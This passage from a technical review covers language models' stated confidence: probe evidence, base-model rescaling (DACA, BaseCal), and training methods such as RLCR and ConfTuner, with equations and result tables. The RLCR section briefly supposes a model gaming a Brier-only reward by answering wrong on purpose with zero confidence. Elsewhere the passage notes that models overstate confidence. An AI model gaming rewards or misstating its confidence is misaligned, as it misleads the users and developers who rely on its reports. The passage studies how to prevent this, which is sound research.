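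Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). If the remainder had been additional evidence about the truth, it should have predicted both.

Probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations showed the same division inside the network. These activations came from the first stage, before the model learned it could withhold its answer.

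| What the probe predicted | AUROC, before the answer | AUROC, just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would later commit to the answer | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The directions for commitment and correctness were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01). Commitment became much easier to predict once the model had answered, which fits the evidence that the model forms an assessment at that point.

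Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with the direction for answer probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80. This seems at odds with the trivia experiment, in which the same model's stated confidence contained much more than answer probability, although the two tests used different kinds of question.

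Much of the evidence would fit together if a model's stated confidence were based on its readiness to commit to an answer. The model could form a real assessment just after it answers, retrieve it when asked for a number, and use it to decide whether to abstain. That assessment could still separate right from wrong answers poorly, and the model could also overstate it when writing the number.

A mistaken estimate of correctness would fit almost as well. If a model has learned a misconception, it may assign the wrong answer a high chance of being right, state high confidence and later keep the answer. Its confidence would then predict whether it keeps the answer better than whether the answer is correct, even though that confidence was an estimate of correctness. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence carries some information about correctness and that a poor estimate can still count as confidence.

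An experiment could separate an estimate of correctness from readiness to commit by changing the consequences of a mistake while keeping the question and answer fixed. If the consequences were worse, the estimate should stay the same, but readiness to commit should fall. The researchers would have to mention the consequences before the answer, so that they could affect the assessment at the line break, and give the model the same answer each time.

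We also don't know how much post-training contributes. Kumaran suggests that it may reward signals that control caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness, but the experiments don't test this. Miao and Ungar found separate directions in a base model, but they asked for confidence before the model had an answer to assess. Repeating the line-break experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version would show whether post-training creates the stored assessment, changes what it represents, or only changes how the model converts it into a number.

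## Can a fine-tuned model's confidence be corrected?

Researchers can greatly reduce a fine-tuned model's calibration error on the kind of question they use for the correction, but the improvement often shrinks on other subjects. They have two main strategies. One uses the confidence of the base model, which is usually better calibrated, and the other trains the fine-tuned model to report how likely its answer is to be right.

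A rise in AUROC is better evidence than a drop in calibration error that a model's confidence now depends on what it knows. Anything that makes an overconfident model less sure, such as presenting its answer as the user's, can lower calibration error even if its confidence still doesn't depend on what it knows.

### Rescaling confidence to match the base model

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It uses the same adjustment as sampling at a different temperature, but only to calculate confidence. For each answer option:

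new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/τ)

At a temperature τ of 2, the procedure takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a split of 0.90 and 0.10 becomes 0.75 and 0.25. The options' ranking by probability stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. Developers normally choose τ using questions whose answers they know.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, correct a fine-tuned model's confidence without known answers by finding the temperature that brings its probabilities closest to the base model's. The straightforward version made fine-tuned models underconfident because the two models sometimes choose different options.

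Suppose a question has two options. The base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while the fine-tuned model gives B 0.9. Raising the temperature can flatten the fine-tuned model's probabilities but can never take B below 0.5. The closest match to the base model is therefore an infinite temperature, which gives each option 0.5. Post-training usually improves accuracy, so B is probably right more often than the base model's 0.3 suggests. Each question like this pushes the temperature up, and the same temperature then lowers confidence on every other question. (Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but with more than two it also depends on how the fine-tuned model scores the rest.)

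Disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the base and fine-tuned models choose the same option. Their answers are then right or wrong together, so a calibrated base model's confidence is a reasonable estimate for both. It may be slightly too low, because a stronger model choosing the same answer is evidence that the answer is right.

The table shows the average ECE over the 57 subjects in MMLU.

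| Fine-tuned model | No correction | DACA | Temperature scaling with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as the version that used known answers. The comparison slightly favors DACA, because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject and had few marked questions in each.

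GPT-4o has no public base version, so Luo and colleagues used small base models from other developers. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B and to 0.080 or less with two others. The correction uses the second model to estimate how often GPT-4o is right and lowers GPT-4o's confidence to match, so it doesn't have to recover anything from GPT-4o's own pretraining. Because it applies a single temperature to every question, a well-learned fact and a guess still get the same confidence after scaling if the model spreads its probability over the options in the same way for both.

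### Scoring the answer with the base model

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, correct each answer separately. The fine-tuned model writes the answer, and the base model then reads the question and answer and assigns a probability to each token:

confidence = sum of the base model's probabilities for the answer's tokens ÷ number of tokens

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "Upp" a probability of 0.90 and "sala" 0.99, which average 0.945. If the base model gives them 0.40 and 0.99, the corrected confidence is the average of those, 0.695. Unlike a single temperature, this method can lower the confidence in Uppsala while hardly changing it for a fact the base model has learned well. One weakness is that the predictable second token raises the average to nearly 70%, although the base model would write "Uppsala" only 40% of the time.

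Running a second model for every answer is expensive, so Tan and colleagues also trained a projection that estimates the base model's final activations from those of the fine-tuned model, h:

estimated base activations = W × h + b

The base model's output layer turns the estimate into token probabilities. To train W and b, the researchers needed both models' activations on the same text, but no correct answers. These are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B:

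| Dataset | No correction | Base model re-scores the answer | Projection | Temperature scaling with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Re-scoring removed most of the error on TriviaQA but less than half on Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Predictable tokens may contribute, and the base model may be less well calibrated on some datasets.

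They conclude from the projection's success that post-training does not entirely destroy the information needed for calibration. The results suggest that the fine-tuned model's activations still contain much of the base model's confidence in an easily readable form. It is less clear how much better this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues show that accuracy is higher among answers above any given confidence cut-off. But a method that lowers confidence leaves fewer answers above the same cut-off, which can raise the accuracy of those answers even if the ranking stays the same. Luo and colleagues' test of DACA has the same problem.

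The projection was stable across subjects. When the researchers trained it on one of the four question-answering datasets and used it on another, its average ECE hardly changed, while that of temperature scaling rose by 0.089. Even so, the figures for Llama imply that temperature scaling would still have the lower average ECE on a new dataset, roughly 0.15 compared with 0.20 for the projection.

### When post-training has changed the facts

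The base model's confidence reflects what it learned before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning teaches a model that Edda Malmqvist was born in Växjö, the base model will still give Växjö a low probability. BaseCal would then assign low confidence to a correct answer. DACA would probably exclude the question when fitting the temperature, because the two models give different answers, but would still apply that temperature to the fine-tuned model's answer.

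Re-scoring answers with the base model should help when fine-tuning has damaged the model's knowledge of a fact. If interference from new facts leads a model to place Milan in Greece, the base model will still give Greece a low probability, and re-scoring will lower the confidence. Both effects are predictions, because neither study tested models deliberately taught new facts. They suggest that BaseCal is better suited to models whose post-training mainly changed their style than to models whose developers updated their knowledge.

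BaseCal also needs the base model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for closed models. Tan and colleagues tested it mainly on short factual answers and left long responses and complex reasoning to future work.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The second strategy changes what the model itself reports. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, extend ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for right answers. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

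reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.6 gets 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 gets 0.27 and stating 1.0 gets 0.20. The highest possible average, p², rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right can get at most 0.16 on average.

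The reward needs both the point for a right answer and the negative Brier score. With the negative Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. The point for a right answer removes this incentive. That point may not be enough with a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded. The same honest attempt would then average −0.07 even with the point included, compared with 0 for the deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore covers only bounded penalties.

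*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from decisions to abstain. In its setup, a user sees only answers whose confidence q reaches a threshold t. A right answer that is shown scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a withheld answer scores 2t − 1. Averaging the score over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

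In one experiment, the prompt stated a confidence threshold and the model was rewarded for abstaining below it, but its refusals hardly changed with the threshold. RLCR has the model state its confidence and lets the user decide whether that is too low. Unlike abstention training, it doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know", because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a slightly positive average reward if the model states 5%.

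### Results on trained and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs in the prompt. Before training, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the trained model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on.

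| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
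| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error on HotpotQA and more than halved it, to 0.21, on unfamiliar tasks. AUROC also rose, so the model had not simply learned to state lower numbers. But an error of 0.21 is still high, and on the unfamiliar tasks the model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

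On HotpotQA, the model probably learned, in part, to notice missing paragraphs, which is different from noticing that its weights lack a fact. The unfamiliar tasks include TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which do test factual knowledge, but the averages don't show how much calibration improved on those two alone.

The ordinarily trained model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, but their ECE was 0.36. The model's outputs therefore already contained the information needed to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct. RLCR taught the model to express similar information as a stated confidence that better matched its accuracy. The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and writing one lowered the ordinarily trained model's ECE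 only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results were less encouraging when Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested RLCR with mathematics as the training task. On unfamiliar tasks, the three models compared as follows before and after RLCR:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.44 → 0.28 | 0.61 → 0.64 |

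The calibration error fell a lot, but AUROC hardly changed. Outside mathematics, these models had mostly learned to state lower confidence, which is another taught behaviour.

RLCR also produced less accurate models than ordinary reinforcement learning in these tests. The Llama model's accuracy on maths was 52.1% instead of 59.5%, though the two Qwen models lost about 2 points or less. Damani and colleagues proved that the behaviour that maximises their reward sacrifices no accuracy, but training may not reach it. Lee and Lee's method has the model also state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises it when confident reasoning leads to a wrong answer. This recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks to 0.16–0.19, but raised AUROC by at most another 0.03.

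Wu and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call calibration a transferable skill. However, their model answered far fewer of these questions correctly, and a model that is nearly always wrong can get a low calibration error just by stating low confidence.

### Training on the confidence number alone

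*ConfTuner* avoids reinforcement learning. After a model answers a question, the method looks at the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence number i from 0 to 100, and minimises:

loss = sum over i of qᵢ × (c − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "30" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.09, or about 0.59. Moving all the probability to "30" lowers the loss to 0.09. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

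Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The last two columns are averages calculated from the paper's results on four datasets the models had not trained on.

| Fine-tuned model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unseen datasets | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
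| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

AUROC rose for all three models on the unseen datasets, which is better evidence of a real improvement than the fall in ECE. But the method was much less effective for Qwen, which stayed badly overconfident even on HotpotQA. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for RLCR, because *ConfTuner* started from fine-tuned models and used a different version of HotpotQA.

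The trained Llama model could also rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A small open model can therefore supply confidence estimates for a closed one. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so the ratings must come from Llama's own knowledge and how difficult the question looks.

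### Too few low numbers to learn from

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence numbers that a model tries. Wang and colleagues also proved that if a model gives one number a probability of 1 − ε, the total training signal for changing its confidence numbers is at most 2ε. A model that states "95%" in 99 out of 100 cases therefore receives a signal of at most 0.02.

*ConfTuner*'s loss covers every number at once, which removes the element of luck, but its push on each number is still proportional to that number's current probability. An ordinary supervised example that ends in "30%" instead pushes that number up in proportion to 1 − q, where q is its current probability, so the push is strongest when the number is rare. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, uses supervised examples from the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. The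 table shows its effect on Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on maths.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On tasks other than maths, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered AUROC. The model had learned to state lower confidence without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. Only combining CalibSFT with RLCR improved both measures substantially. RLCR alone did raise AUROC on the maths benchmarks, so rarely stating low confidence seems to hinder learning without preventing it.

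Supervised training can face the same shortage. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The confidence target for a question was 5% if none of the ten answers was right, 95% if all of them were, and in between otherwise. Despite the paper's title, these targets measure the model's success rate, not its self-consistency, so computing them requires the correct answers.

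The pre-registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. Nearly all of these questions had high confidence targets, so the model learned to state about 95% confidence whatever the question. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and the experiment failed under the rules set in advance.

Putting the other 893 questions back raised AUROC to 0.77. A control model trained on the same confidence values, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.50, so the improvement depended on matching the values to the questions. But the model almost always stated 5% or 95%, and it was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. On MMLU, which it had not trained on, AUROC was only 0.62. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also fell by about 7.5 percentage points. The first version lost about as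 much accuracy, so the false answers were probably not the main cause. The result needs replication because the change to the method came after the failure.

### Reading confidence from a separate output

A model doesn't have to write its confidence as a number. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low, and compare their probabilities after the model has answered:

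confidence = P(H) ÷ [P(H) + P(L)]

If P(H) is 0.03 and P(L) is 0.01, the confidence is 0.75. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly because computing it involves no sampling. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer.

When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on code and tested it on maths, this method had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. They tested transfer only between these two subjects, both of which require reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on questions about birthplaces.

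They also found an improvement that needs no new training. For a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, they averaged all the confidence numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. On maths, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, so sampling a single number had lost useful information. ECE stayed at about 0.19, and the average was as overconfident as before.

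Some forms of reinforcement learning already produce a separate confidence estimate. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will receive. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found that this prediction worked well as a measure of confidence without extra training.

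Separate confidence estimators vary in how well they transfer to new settings. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a companion that learns to estimate confidence while the main model trains. When researchers used a companion from one stage of training at another, AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89. The companion transferred less consistently to models at later stages of RLCR, perhaps because that training had changed their internal representations more. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence information read from a model's activations transferred between similar datasets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. An estimator that works on equations may therefore have learned to recognise faulty solutions, which would help little in detecting factual errors such as an invented birthplace.

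### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Correct answers needed? | Evidence of transfer to new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Answer probabilities | Very low | Yes | ECE rose by 0.09 on average on a new dataset |
| DACA | Answer probabilities and any well-calibrated base model | Low | No | Not a test of transfer, since the researchers refitted it for each subject |
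| BaseCal, re-scoring | The model's own base version | A second model run for every answer | No | Nothing to refit, but ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 for Llama |
| BaseCal, projection | Both models' activations in training, then the base output layer | Low after training | No | Stable across four factual datasets, but often with a high ECE |
| RLCR | Weights that can be trained | High | Yes | ECE fell on unfamiliar tasks, but AUROC rose clearly in only some tests |
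| *ConfTuner* | Weights that can be trained | Minutes of training | Yes | ECE and AUROC improved on average, with large differences between models |
| Two reserved tokens | Weights that can be trained, and token probabilities in use | High | Yes | Tested only between maths and code |

A developer who has the base model but no marked answers can start with BaseCal for short factual questions or DACA for multiple-choice ones. A developer with a few thousand marked answers can try ConfTuner first, since it takes little compute. RLCR makes most sense for a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning.

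A user who sees only a closed model's text can still grade a few hundred of its answers on the relevant subject and compare the grades with its stated confidence. If correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, rescaling the confidence to match the observed accuracy may be enough. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the user needs another signal, such as repeated sampling or a second model's rating.
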